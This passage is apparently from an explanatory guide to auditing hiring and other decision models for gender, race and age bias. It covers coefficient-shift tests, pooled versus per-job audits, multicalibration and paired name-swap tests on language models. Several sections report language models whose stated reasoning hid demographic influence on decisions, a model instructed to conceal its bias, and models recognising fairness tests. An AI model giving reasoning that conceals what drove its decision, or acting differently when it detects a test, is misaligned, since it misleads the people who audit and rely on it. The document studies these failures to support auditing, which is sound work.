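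Sonna and Grastien present this method as a proof of concept, with ten yes/no features. The method depends on rules without exceptions. One woman with a car loan would break the rule in the example, even if 99% of the people it described were men. For combinations that make a gender highly likely but not certain, a classifier or a search like Yeom and colleagues' is more suitable.

### Refitting the model with the attribute included

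The coefficient-shift test uses omitted-variable bias to detect a proxy. The auditor fits a regression without the protected attribute, then refits it with the attribute included. If an input's coefficient changes, its original coefficient included some of the attribute's effect. In the career-gap example, the coefficient on the gap moves from −4 to 0, so all of the gap's apparent effect came from gender.

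The test can also separate a real effect from a proxy effect. If gaps really lowered marks by 2 points, the coefficient would move from −6 to −2. If gaps really raised marks by 4 points, it would move from 0 to 4, revealing a proxy effect that the original coefficient had hidden. The test also works for weak clues. With 100 of them and the same biased raters, each coefficient would move from −0.5 to 0, given enough data to measure such small changes.

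Regulators have adopted the idea for race. Huang and Hooker describe a 2023 draft rule for life insurance from Colorado's insurance regulator. The rule would require insurers to fit regressions with and without race, and to treat any non-traditional input whose coefficient shifts as a possible contributor to unfair discrimination. The US Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to study whether credit-based scores in car insurance stood in for race and neighbourhood income. In 2024, New York's financial regulator proposed that insurers show that their inputs are not proxies for protected classes, and Huang and Hooker suggest using this test to show it.

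They also found a statistical error that can make the test miss proxies. An auditor needs to know whether a shift is larger than chance would produce, and the usual formula adds the variances of the two coefficients as if they came from independent samples. But both regressions use the same prices, so the coefficients rise and fall together. The correct variance of the difference is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2·Cov(φ, φ′)

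where φ and φ′ are the coefficients without and with the attribute. If the two coefficients have equal variances and a correlation of 0.993, including the covariance shrinks the standard error by 92%.

Huang and Hooker examined quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for the same driver in 923 zip codes. The attribute was whether at least half of a zip code's residents were non-white, and the suspected proxy was the average cost of claims there. No insurer's coefficient shifted significantly under the usual formula, but all 34 did under the corrected one. Huang and Hooker flagged only the 16 insurers whose coefficient shifted by more than 10%, a threshold they describe as their own judgement. Those shifts ranged from 10.2% to 22.2%. They present the results as an illustration because the data cover areas instead of individuals and only one type of driver.

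The test's result depends on whether the auditor uses real outcomes or a model's output. When the auditor predicts the raters' marks, adding gender moves the career gap's coefficient from −4 to 0. A model that receives only the career gap always predicts 62 or 66, so the gap explains its output completely. If the auditor ran the test on those predictions, the coefficient would stay at −4 with or without gender, and the auditor would miss a clear example of a proxy.

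The Illinois study used prices, which are an output. The coefficient on claims costs could shift because prices also depended on inputs the regression left out, such as each insurer's own ratings of different areas. The shift is evidence that prices vary with an area's racial make-up in ways that claims costs do not explain, but it does not show that claims costs are the proxy. The Federal Trade Commission avoided this problem by studying the cost of claims, which is a real outcome.

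## Comparing outcomes between groups and within subgroups

An outcome audit compares a model's decisions about different groups, such as women and men. The auditor needs a record of the decisions and of each person's group, but does not need to see the model or its inputs. Unlike a test of the inputs, the audit shows whether women and men fared differently, but it does not establish why.

### How the audit works

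Suppose a hiring model has assessed 400 women and 600 men, and has shortlisted 180 of the women (45%) and 330 of the men (55%). The difference is 10 percentage points. Another set of applicants would give a slightly different figure, so the auditor also calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true difference in about 95% of such audits. The standard error of the difference is

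√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. Here it is 3.2 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 3.7 to 16.3 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The ratio of the two rates is 45/55, or 0.82, which narrowly satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.72 to 0.93. With this many applicants, the auditor can be fairly sure that the model favours men but can't tell whether the true ratio is above 0.8.

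The same calculation works for error rates, such as how often a model misses a disease in older and younger patients. Error rates are harder to measure in hiring, because an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### When differences cancel out

Suppose a model scores equally qualified women and men for two jobs, and 100 women and 100 men apply for each.

| | Men's average score | Women's average score | Difference |
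|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| Nursing | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Both jobs together | 70 | 70 | 0 |

An auditor who pools the two jobs will find no difference, although the model treats women and men differently in both. The pooled result also depends on the mix of jobs, so two careful audits of the same model could reach opposite conclusions. If 70% of the women and 70% of the men had applied for engineering, women would have averaged 2 points less than men. If 30% of each had, women would have averaged 2 points more.

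Pooling applicants across jobs can also produce a gender difference that exists in neither job. Suppose a model shortlists 50% of applicants for engineering and 20% for nursing, regardless of gender. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women apply for engineering and the rest apply for nursing, the model will shortlist 44% of men and 26% of women overall.

### Disparities that pooled audits missed

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling had concealed disparities in a real hiring system. The study examined pymetrics, a company that asks job applicants to play 12 or 16 short games intended to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model then either recommends an applicant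 or does not. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

The earlier *pymetrics audit result whitepaper* examined the company's source code and concluded that its process produced models that met the four-fifths rule for gender and race. Researchers at pymetrics had also found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny, but they had combined the results for all positions. When Bommasani and colleagues combined the results, they too found that every racial group passed.

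They then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's recommendation rate failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 | 14.7% |
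| Black | 52.5% | 82 | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 | 0.8% |
| Women | 55.1% | 17 | 0.6% |
| Men | 55.7% | 1 | 0.02% |

US guidelines assess each job separately, so the results for individual positions matter more than the pooled ones. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, explains the difference with the example of a model that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Pooling the jobs lets these opposite disparities cancel out. This is probably only part of the explanation, because just four positions had adverse impact on White applicants. Large disparities in about a tenth of positions are also easy to miss when an auditor averages them with small ones in the rest.

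The study does not establish what caused the disparities. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that she guessed behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants pop balloons, and people living in poverty may approach risk differently from people who have always had enough money. Bana also pointed out that the employees whose results pymetrics uses for training may not be a diverse group.

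The study found adverse impact on women in only 17 positions, so its findings about race do not carry over directly to gender, and it is not evidence of widespread hidden gender bias in these games. It did not examine age, but processing speed tends to decline with age and could act as a proxy for it.

The reasons for testing each position separately apply to any protected attribute. Bommasani and colleagues warn that official guidance for New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates hiring algorithms, does not distinguish pooled results from results for each position. The guidance's worked example appears to merge data from different employers.

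### Language models that write and screen résumés

In November 2026, PNAS published a study in which gender differences cancelled out almost completely. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers used six language models to generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, randomly assigning a gender in the instructions, and then measured how language models screened the applications. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), the Bocconi University team's preregistered plan, also included a version in which the model received no information about gender.

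The average difference in screening scores between men and women was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. The results also varied between models and depended on whether the researchers stated the applicant's gender or only implied it with a name.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, discussed the size of these differences in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions. Scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations, and recommended salaries differed by 1.6% on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. Even small differences like these can put a candidate below a cut-off. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points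 less likely to pass the first screening. Carrasco Farré recommends auditing each occupation separately, because a system that is unfair in individual occupations would pass an audit of averages.

He also noted that telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while telling them to favour women changed scores by more than 20%. A developer who relied on such instructions could leave the bias in place or replace it with a much larger one.

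The PNAS results are easier to interpret than the pymetrics results because the researchers randomly assigned each applicant's gender. The women and men who applied through pymetrics may have differed in ways that mattered for the job. In the PNAS study, a consistent difference must come from how the models responded to gender, either when they wrote the résumés or when they screened them.

The résumés also contained a strong proxy. Bot Mutiny reports that a classifier could still identify the assigned gender from the text with 81% accuracy after the researchers removed direct references to gender. Deleting names and pronouns from a résumé written by a language model may therefore do little to conceal the applicant's gender. People's own résumés could reveal more or less than these artificial ones, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't establish how much the screening models relied on the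 remaining clues.

Earlier studies disagreed about which gender language models favour. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, used 332,044 real job advertisements and found that most of the models they tested favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, found that models slightly favoured women. Carrasco Farré thinks that cancellation between occupations explains such contradictions, and the engineering and nursing example shows that the mix of jobs alone can reverse the average. The studies also differed in their models and methods, which may be another reason. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the preference for women came from post-training, a later stage of training that developers use partly to correct biases.

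Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in artificial CVs designed to represent the Mexican labour market. A language model scored women's CVs higher for truck-driving jobs when the researchers presented the candidates as men, and scored men's CVs higher for nursing and primary teaching when they presented the candidates as women. The effect of age also differed between occupations, which is a reason to audit age job by job as well.

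### Searching for badly served subgroups

Occupation is an obvious way to divide applicants, but a model may treat people badly in a combination of groups that nobody has thought to check. Suppose a model predicts that each of 4,000 applicants has a 50% chance of doing well in a job, with 1,000 applicants in each combination of gender and age group. The table shows the share in each combination who did well.

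| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Men | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The predictions are correct on average for women, for men and for each age group. But they are 10 points too low for older women and younger men, and 10 points too high for younger women and older men.

Multicalibration is a standard that rules out such errors. A model is multicalibrated if, within every group on a chosen list and at every level of prediction, its average prediction is close to the share of people who had the predicted outcome. The groups can overlap. To check a model, the auditor takes the following steps:

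1. List the groups, for example every combination of up to three attributes, and leave out those with too few people.
2. Divide each group into bands according to the model's prediction, such as 45–55%.
3. In each band, subtract the average prediction from the share of people who had the outcome.
4. Report every band where the difference is larger than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 points.

In the example, these steps would identify all four combinations of gender and age.

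A developer can also use this procedure to repair the model by adding the difference to the predictions in the band with the largest error. They then check every group again, because raising older women's predictions also changes the average for women as a whole. Each correction reduces the model's mean squared error on the data by wd², where w is the band's share of all applicants and d is the difference. For older women, the reduction is 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025. The process eventually stops because the error cannot fall below zero.

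With ten yes/no attributes, an auditor can define 1,160 groups using up to three attributes at a time. A faster method than checking every group is to train a decision tree to predict the model's errors and then examine the branches where the errors are largest. But a tree that chooses one attribute at a time could miss the pattern in the table, because neither gender nor age alone predicts the errors.

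Slice discovery methods look for subgroups in image data, which has no columns of attributes to combine. They group images that have similar internal representations in the model and search for clusters with a high error rate. Someone then has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. If the images are X-rays and the shared feature is the patients' age, people may not be able to see it in the images, but they could find it by comparing the patients' records.

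### False alarms from testing many groups

If an auditor tests enough groups, chance alone will make some appear badly treated. At a 5% significance level, 20 independent tests of a fair model have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing 1,160 groups would produce 58 false alarms on average.

Bommasani and colleagues dealt with this problem with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor reports. For each test, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The auditor then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. Finally, the auditor finds the last p-value that does not exceed its threshold and reports that result and all those before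 it.

Suppose five of ten tests produce p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041, and the other five produce p-values above 0.05. The first five thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The third p-value is the last one within its threshold, so the auditor reports three results. Without the correction, the auditor would have reported the five below 0.05.

In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact from 136 to 82 for Black applicants, from 75 to 47 for Asian applicants and from 46 to 6 for Hispanic applicants. Most of the apparent cases for Hispanic applicants could therefore have been due to chance, although some of the cases excluded by the correction may still be real. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate individual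 employers.

The researchers also tested combinations of gender and race. Positions with adverse impact on Black women received 43.8% of Black women's applications, although an audit by gender alone had found adverse impact affecting only 0.6% of women's applications. Race seems to account for most of this difference, since the figure for Black men was 35.4%. Testing more groups also makes a finding of adverse impact more likely, because each group's rate is compared with the highest, which is more likely to be unusually high by chance when there are more groups.

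Smaller groups also make real differences harder to detect. The PNAS study generated an average of 360 résumés per occupation. An auditor with 360 applicants for a job would usually miss a difference of 4.8 percentage points in pass rates, because detecting it reliably takes about 1,700 people of each gender if about half of applicants pass. Combining similar occupations, such as all those where fewer than 10% of workers are women, provides more data without mixing jobs where the bias favors men with jobs where it favors women.

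If a search has suggested a subgroup, the auditor should test it on people whose records were not used in the search. One way is to search a random half of the data and test only the few worst results on the other half.

### Auditing without demographic records

Gender was missing for 52% of the applicants in the pymetrics data, and race for 60%. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect this information, so an auditor may have no data for some positions. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing values, and they tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect their results to underestimate the total adverse impact.

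An auditor can sometimes infer the missing attribute. First names usually indicate gender and may give a rough idea of age, because the popularity of names changes over time. A graduation year is a better clue to age. An address can help infer race, and sometimes age, but it reveals little about gender because most neighbourhoods have similar numbers of women and men.

If mistakes in inferring gender are unrelated to the model's decisions, they make a real difference between women and men look smaller. The measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by a + b − 1, where a is the share of people labelled as women who are women, and b is the share of people labelled as men who are men. If both are 81%, the factor is 0.62, so a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.2. An auditor who knows a and b can divide the measured difference by this factor to recover the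 true one.

This correction fails if the model relies on the same clues as the auditor. Suppose that 80 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men have first names that the auditor's software labels as female. The hiring model shortlists 40% of applicants with those names and 50% of the others, so it shortlists 42% of the women and 48% of the men, a true difference of 6 points. The auditor compares applicants by the software's labels and measures a difference of 10 points. Dividing by 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 raises the estimate to 16.7 points, even further from the true difference.

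The auditor could ask a sample of applicants for their gender and age, then check the inferences separately for those the model accepted and those it rejected. The sample could still be misleading if the people who answer differ from those who do not.

### When the label is biased

An auditor can compare shortlisting rates without knowing who was qualified, but comparing errors requires a label that records this. If the label has the same bias as the model, the audit can miss the bias or even suggest that the model favours the group it harms.

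In the earlier career-gap example, biased raters gave women 60 points on average and men 70. The table compares these averages with three models' average predictions.

| Inputs to the model | Women's average prediction | Men's average prediction | What the audit finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither career gap nor gender | 65 | 65 | Women 5 points too high, men 5 points too low |
| Career gap | 64.4 | 65.6 | Women 4.4 points too high, men 4.4 points too low |
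| Career gap and gender | 60 | 70 | No error for either group |

The model that reproduces all of the raters' bias passes the audit, while the one that treats everyone equally has the largest errors. The model with only the career gap uses it as a proxy and disadvantages women, yet in the audit it appears too generous to them. A search based on multicalibration would have the same problem, and a developer who followed its results would lower women's predictions.

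To find the bias, an auditor needs evidence that does not depend on the raters, just as Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' illnesses instead of their costs. In her interview with Smith, Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the first stage of screening and see how they do, which would provide results for people the model would have rejected. But if the managers who assess the new employees share the raters' bias, the new records will contain it too, so the employer would need a more objective measure of the employees' work.

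## Changing the demographic signal and watching the decision

An outcome audit may find that a model recommends fewer women than men, but the women and men may differ in ways that matter for the job. A paired test removes those differences. The auditor gives the model two versions of one application that differ only in a signal of gender or age, such as a first name, and compares the decisions. If the decisions differ in the same direction across many applications, the change in the signal caused the difference. The auditor must be able to submit applications but doesn't need to see inside the model or know any real person's gender.

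### From employers to language models

Economists first used this kind of experiment on human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in which they sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago under names typical of Black or White Americans. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). A later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, found a gap of 1.6 points.

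An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so these researchers compared averages over many similar résumés. A language model can process each request with no memory of the last one, so an auditor can submit exactly the same résumé under both names.

Gao and colleagues did this with models from eight developers. They showed each model a real US job posting and a fictitious candidate, and asked it to answer in one word whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. For gender, they tested 13 models on 48,048 pairs each. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023.

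| Decisions on the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same for both names | 45,471 |
| Yes for the man only | 1,750 |
| Yes for the woman only | 827 |

### Counting the decisions that flip

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decision flips. If the name had no effect, about half of the flips would favour the man and half the woman. The test measures how far the two counts depart from this:

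χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

where b is the number of flips that favour one group and c is the number that favour the other. Here χ² is 922²/2,577, or about 330. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The size of the effect is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of pairs, so the model favoured men by 923/48,048, or 1.9 percentage points.

The sample needed for a paired test depends on how often decisions flip. For 80% power at 5% significance, it is approximately

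n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f/g²

where f is the share of pairs that flip and g is the gap between the groups. Take the earlier hiring model that interviews 50% of men and 47% of equally qualified women. Suppose that changing the name flips 8% of its decisions, of which 5.5% favour the man and 2.5% the woman. The auditor needs 7.84 × 0.08/0.0009, or about 700 pairs. Comparing separate samples of women and men would take about 4,350 people in each group. The saving comes from giving the model the same qualifications twice, so that differences between applicants no longer obscure the effect of the name.

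If 20% of decisions flipped, detecting the same gap would take about 1,740 pairs. Language models can add flips because they often choose words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Auditors can reduce this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely word each time.

A large number of flips is not by itself evidence of bias. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. Changing a name to suggest another gender or race pushed, on average, 46% of the top five résumés out of the top five. But replacing a name with another from the same group changed the rankings about as much. In one model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of résumés out of the top five.

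An auditor therefore needs a control, such as swapping one woman's name for another, and should compare how often the decision changes in each direction of a gender swap. That same model, mistral-embed, dropped 63% of top-five résumés when a man's name became a woman's, but only 28% when a woman's name became a man's. General instability would not produce so large a gap. The other three models were more likely to drop a résumé when a woman's name became a man's.

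### Bias that appears only in realistic tests

A model can pass a paired test and then fail when the auditor makes the task more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns, which signalled race and gender. Every request included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

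The researchers first tested four open models on a simple version of the task, and the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in each. They then added the employer's name, Meta, with job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In one model, Mistral Small 24B, the difference rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Differences of 6 to 9 points appeared in Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The largest difference in the paper's main results was 12 points. The gender results followed a similar pattern and favoured women, though the effects were generally smaller.

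The effects of small changes to the task were hard to predict. The racial difference in the three commercial models disappeared when the models had to give reasons before answering, then returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. One of the anti-bias instructions ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups, but the models still favoured Black and female candidates on average across the four instructions.

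This may be partly because a name can change a decision only when the application is close to the cut-off. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% in the realistic one, so many more candidates may have been near the cut-off in the realistic test. An auditor should therefore use the employer's own instructions and check that the model accepts about as many candidates as the employer would.

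Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy other than names by adding one line to anonymous résumés, stating that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Open models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities, but acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and academic focus. Morehouse also signals gender because it is a men's college. The researchers' best evidence that race mattered is that altering the models' internal representation of race greatly reduced the effect.

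### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text can fail to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined it for Claude 4 Sonnet in a test where the model chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. The decision flipped for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender as a factor in any of them.

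In one pair, the candidate had about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When it was Todd Baker, the model listed much the same strengths but rejected the candidate, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. A reviewer who read only one of the explanations would probably find it reasonable.

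The 63 résumés come from one model in one setting. Keyword searches and a second language model also found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in tests where those models showed significant bias. For these models, an auditor couldn't treat the lack of any mention of gender as evidence that it had no effect. Reasoning that does cite gender is more useful, but it doesn't prove that gender changed the decision.

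### Searching for unmentioned signals automatically

Paired tests normally require the auditor to choose the signal. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this choice and looked specifically for signals that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. Their pipeline has five parts:

1. **Hypotheses.** The pipeline sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and lists features that might influence a decision. It does not see the tested model's answers.
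2. **Paired edits.** Another language model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes or weakens it. A third model rejects features whose edits also change something else. This removed 42% of the candidates.
3. **Check of the chain of thought.** The pipeline drops a feature if the tested model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications. It later applies the same limit to the pairs whose decisions flip.
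4. **Statistical test.** McNemar's test compares the flips in each direction. To limit false alarms, the pipeline divides the 5% significance level by the number of features it tests, which is called a Bonferroni correction.
5. **Early stopping.** The pipeline starts with 200 pairs per feature and doubles the number at each stage. It stops early if the evidence is already very strong, or if the feature has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance.

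The rule for stopping on strong evidence is strict at first because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. With 50 features, the final threshold is 0.05/50 = 0.001, but to stop halfway through the data, the p-value must be below about 0.000003. Early stopping saved roughly a third of the requests.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The table shows the gender effects it found, all of which favoured women.

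| Task | Applications | Models with an unmentioned gender effect | Size of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 points |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 points |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 points |

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected a university applicant called Christopher Taylor because of a low test score. It admitted Christina Taylor, who had the same record, reasoning that the score might not reflect her ability. A single pair could differ by chance, since the researchers used a temperature of 0.7. Over 1,290 pairs, however, the model's admission rate was 4.3 percentage points higher for the female versions, and it cited gender in only about 11% of the flipped decisions.

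The pipeline found gender and race signals without being told to look for them, as well as signals that earlier studies of these tasks had not tested. QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was 4 percentage points higher for job applicants whose résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, although the job did not require it. Three models approved more loans for applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two did so for applicants who wrote formally.

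Spanish may have been a proxy for ethnicity. To test this, the researchers added fluency in different languages to 200 résumés and ran them through four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2 points. A general preference for multilingual applicants would not explain this difference. The evidence is weak, however, because none of these effects survived the full pipeline's corrections.

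### How far to trust the pipeline

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the pipeline could find hidden bias by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain features without admitting it. The pipeline detected 34 of 40 such biases. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the pipeline correctly flagged none of the 40 as hidden.

The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals for the 52 effects they reported, and about a third of the intervals included zero. These intervals are too wide, because the method used to calculate them is meant for two independent samples and ignores the pairing. McNemar's test takes the pairing into account, so it is the better guide to whether an effect is real.

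A more important limit for an auditor is that the pipeline excludes any bias the model mentions in its reasoning. In hiring, English proficiency changed the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any effect in the main results, but the pipeline excluded it because the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases partly because it often commented on applicants' demographics. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which the pipeline could count as citing that background. An auditor who wants to know whether gender affects decisions should run the statistical test without filtering out the biases the model mentions.

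The pipeline can also miss a proxy that the first language model does not think of. It did not report an effect of age, but age may still have had one, since the pipeline may have dropped it for another reason. The hiring task covered only software engineering, so the results cannot show whether the preference for women would hold in other occupations.

### Why studies disagree about gender

Paired tests have produced conflicting results about which gender language models favour. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for the same job, then swapped the names and asked again. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*,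 asked Gemini 2.0 Flash how likely a client would be to hire each of 10,800 artificial freelancers.

| Study | Question to the model | Effect of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Interview this candidate, yes or no? | GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points; ten newer models favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points; two showed no clear effect |
| VoxDev | Score from 0 to 100 | All five models favoured women, GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 0.45 points |
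| Rozado | Which of two candidates is better? | All 22 models favoured women, choosing them 56.9% of the time |
| Rozado | Score from 1 to 10 | Women scored very slightly higher |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Probability of hiring, on a 10-point scale | Very small on average |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction of the bias reversed as developers changed their post-training methods. Developers may have overcorrected a bias against women, then moved closer to neutrality. The change over time fits this explanation, but the study included only one model from 2023. VoxDev's experiment found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently the same model, favoured women, so the model's age cannot be the whole explanation.

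The form of the question also matters. When Rozado asked for separate scores, no individual model showed a significant gender difference, although all had favoured women in direct comparisons. A very slight preference can decide a choice between two similar candidates but will rarely change a whole-number score. The models also chose the first candidate listed 63.5% of the time, so an auditor who always listed women first would greatly exaggerate the bias in their favour.

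*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because it collected three kinds of decision about the same 2,484 résumés. It created 12 versions of each résumé, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and varied the type of signal and the recruiter role the model played. The results on bias differed between the three kinds of decision.

Occupation may explain other contradictions, since it seems to change the direction of the bias in some tests and its size in others. The direction differed between jobs in the PNAS study that Bot Mutiny described. Rozado found a preference for women in nearly all 70 occupations, and a stronger one in those where more women work. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which was set at a Japanese company, found that five models favoured women in both finance and healthcare, with a slightly larger effect in finance.

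An average close to zero can also conceal unequal treatment. Hoffmann and colleagues varied each freelancer's skills, experience, price and reputation independently of the name. The model gave little weight to gender itself, but the weight it gave to the qualifications differed between groups. An auditor can detect this with a paired test by measuring the effect of the name separately for strong and weak candidates.

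### Results for newer models

A large test of more recent models found almost no demographic bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 hiring, lending and medical triage requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. The applications differed only in names that signalled race and gender. None of the 36 preplanned comparisons, including the main one between Black and White job applicants, was significant after correction for multiple tests.

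The models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model a request it had received earlier, to rank four identical applications under different names, and asked what the request was for. The model described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models ranked all such candidates equally, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference.

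To disguise the test, the researchers gave the models applications of varying quality and rotated the names among them, so that each racial group had strong and weak applications equally often. The models then described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and they still showed no significant bias. The results for ranking job applicants ruled out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the results for lending and triage did not.

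The requests were short and gave no details about a real employer, much like the tests in which Karvonen and Marks found little bias. The results are therefore good evidence that names alone have little effect in simple tasks, but they don't show how these models would behave with an employer's full instructions. Gao and colleagues' finding of no clear gender effect in GPT-5.4-mini has the same limitation.

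### Testing for age

Researchers have paid much less attention to age. Karvonen and Marks did not test it, and Seshadri and colleagues left it to future work. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models about the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and about the same claim with the groups reversed, so that a general tendency to agree would not look like a preference. Nine models leaned towards older workers, mostly weakly. But a model's answers about workers in general may not match its decisions about individual applicants.

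An auditor can run a paired test for age by changing the graduation year on a résumé, but this is harder than changing a name. Suppose an applicant graduated in 2012 and lists 14 years of work since. Changing the year to 1987 makes the applicant appear 25 years older, but also leaves a 25-year gap before the first listed job. If the auditor fills the gap with earlier jobs, the older applicant has more experience. Either way, a difference in the decisions could come from the gap or the added experience instead of age.

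One solution is to list only the last ten years of work, as many people do, and vary just the graduation year between versions. The model may still treat the older applicant as more experienced. The auditor could state the total years of relevant experience in both versions, but then the older applicant appears to have changed careers. Where applicants normally give a date of birth, changing it raises the same problem if the rest of the résumé suggests a different age. No single edit isolates age, so an auditor should try several and check whether they give the same result.

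The auditor should also vary experience alone to learn how much the model rewards it. If ten more years of experience raise a score by 3 points, and the same ten years combined with an earlier graduation year raise it by 1, the earlier graduation year seems to lower the score by 2 points.

### What changing a name leaves in place

Seshadri and colleagues note that first names can indicate age, social class and region as well as gender. If an auditor compares one man's name with one woman's, a difference in the model's decision could come from any of these. Using many names for each gender makes it less likely that one unusual name will determine the result. Seshadri's team used 100 names per group and, when swapping names within a group, matched them by how often they appear in a large collection of text. Neither step helps if, for instance, most of the women's names suggest a younger generation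 than the men's.

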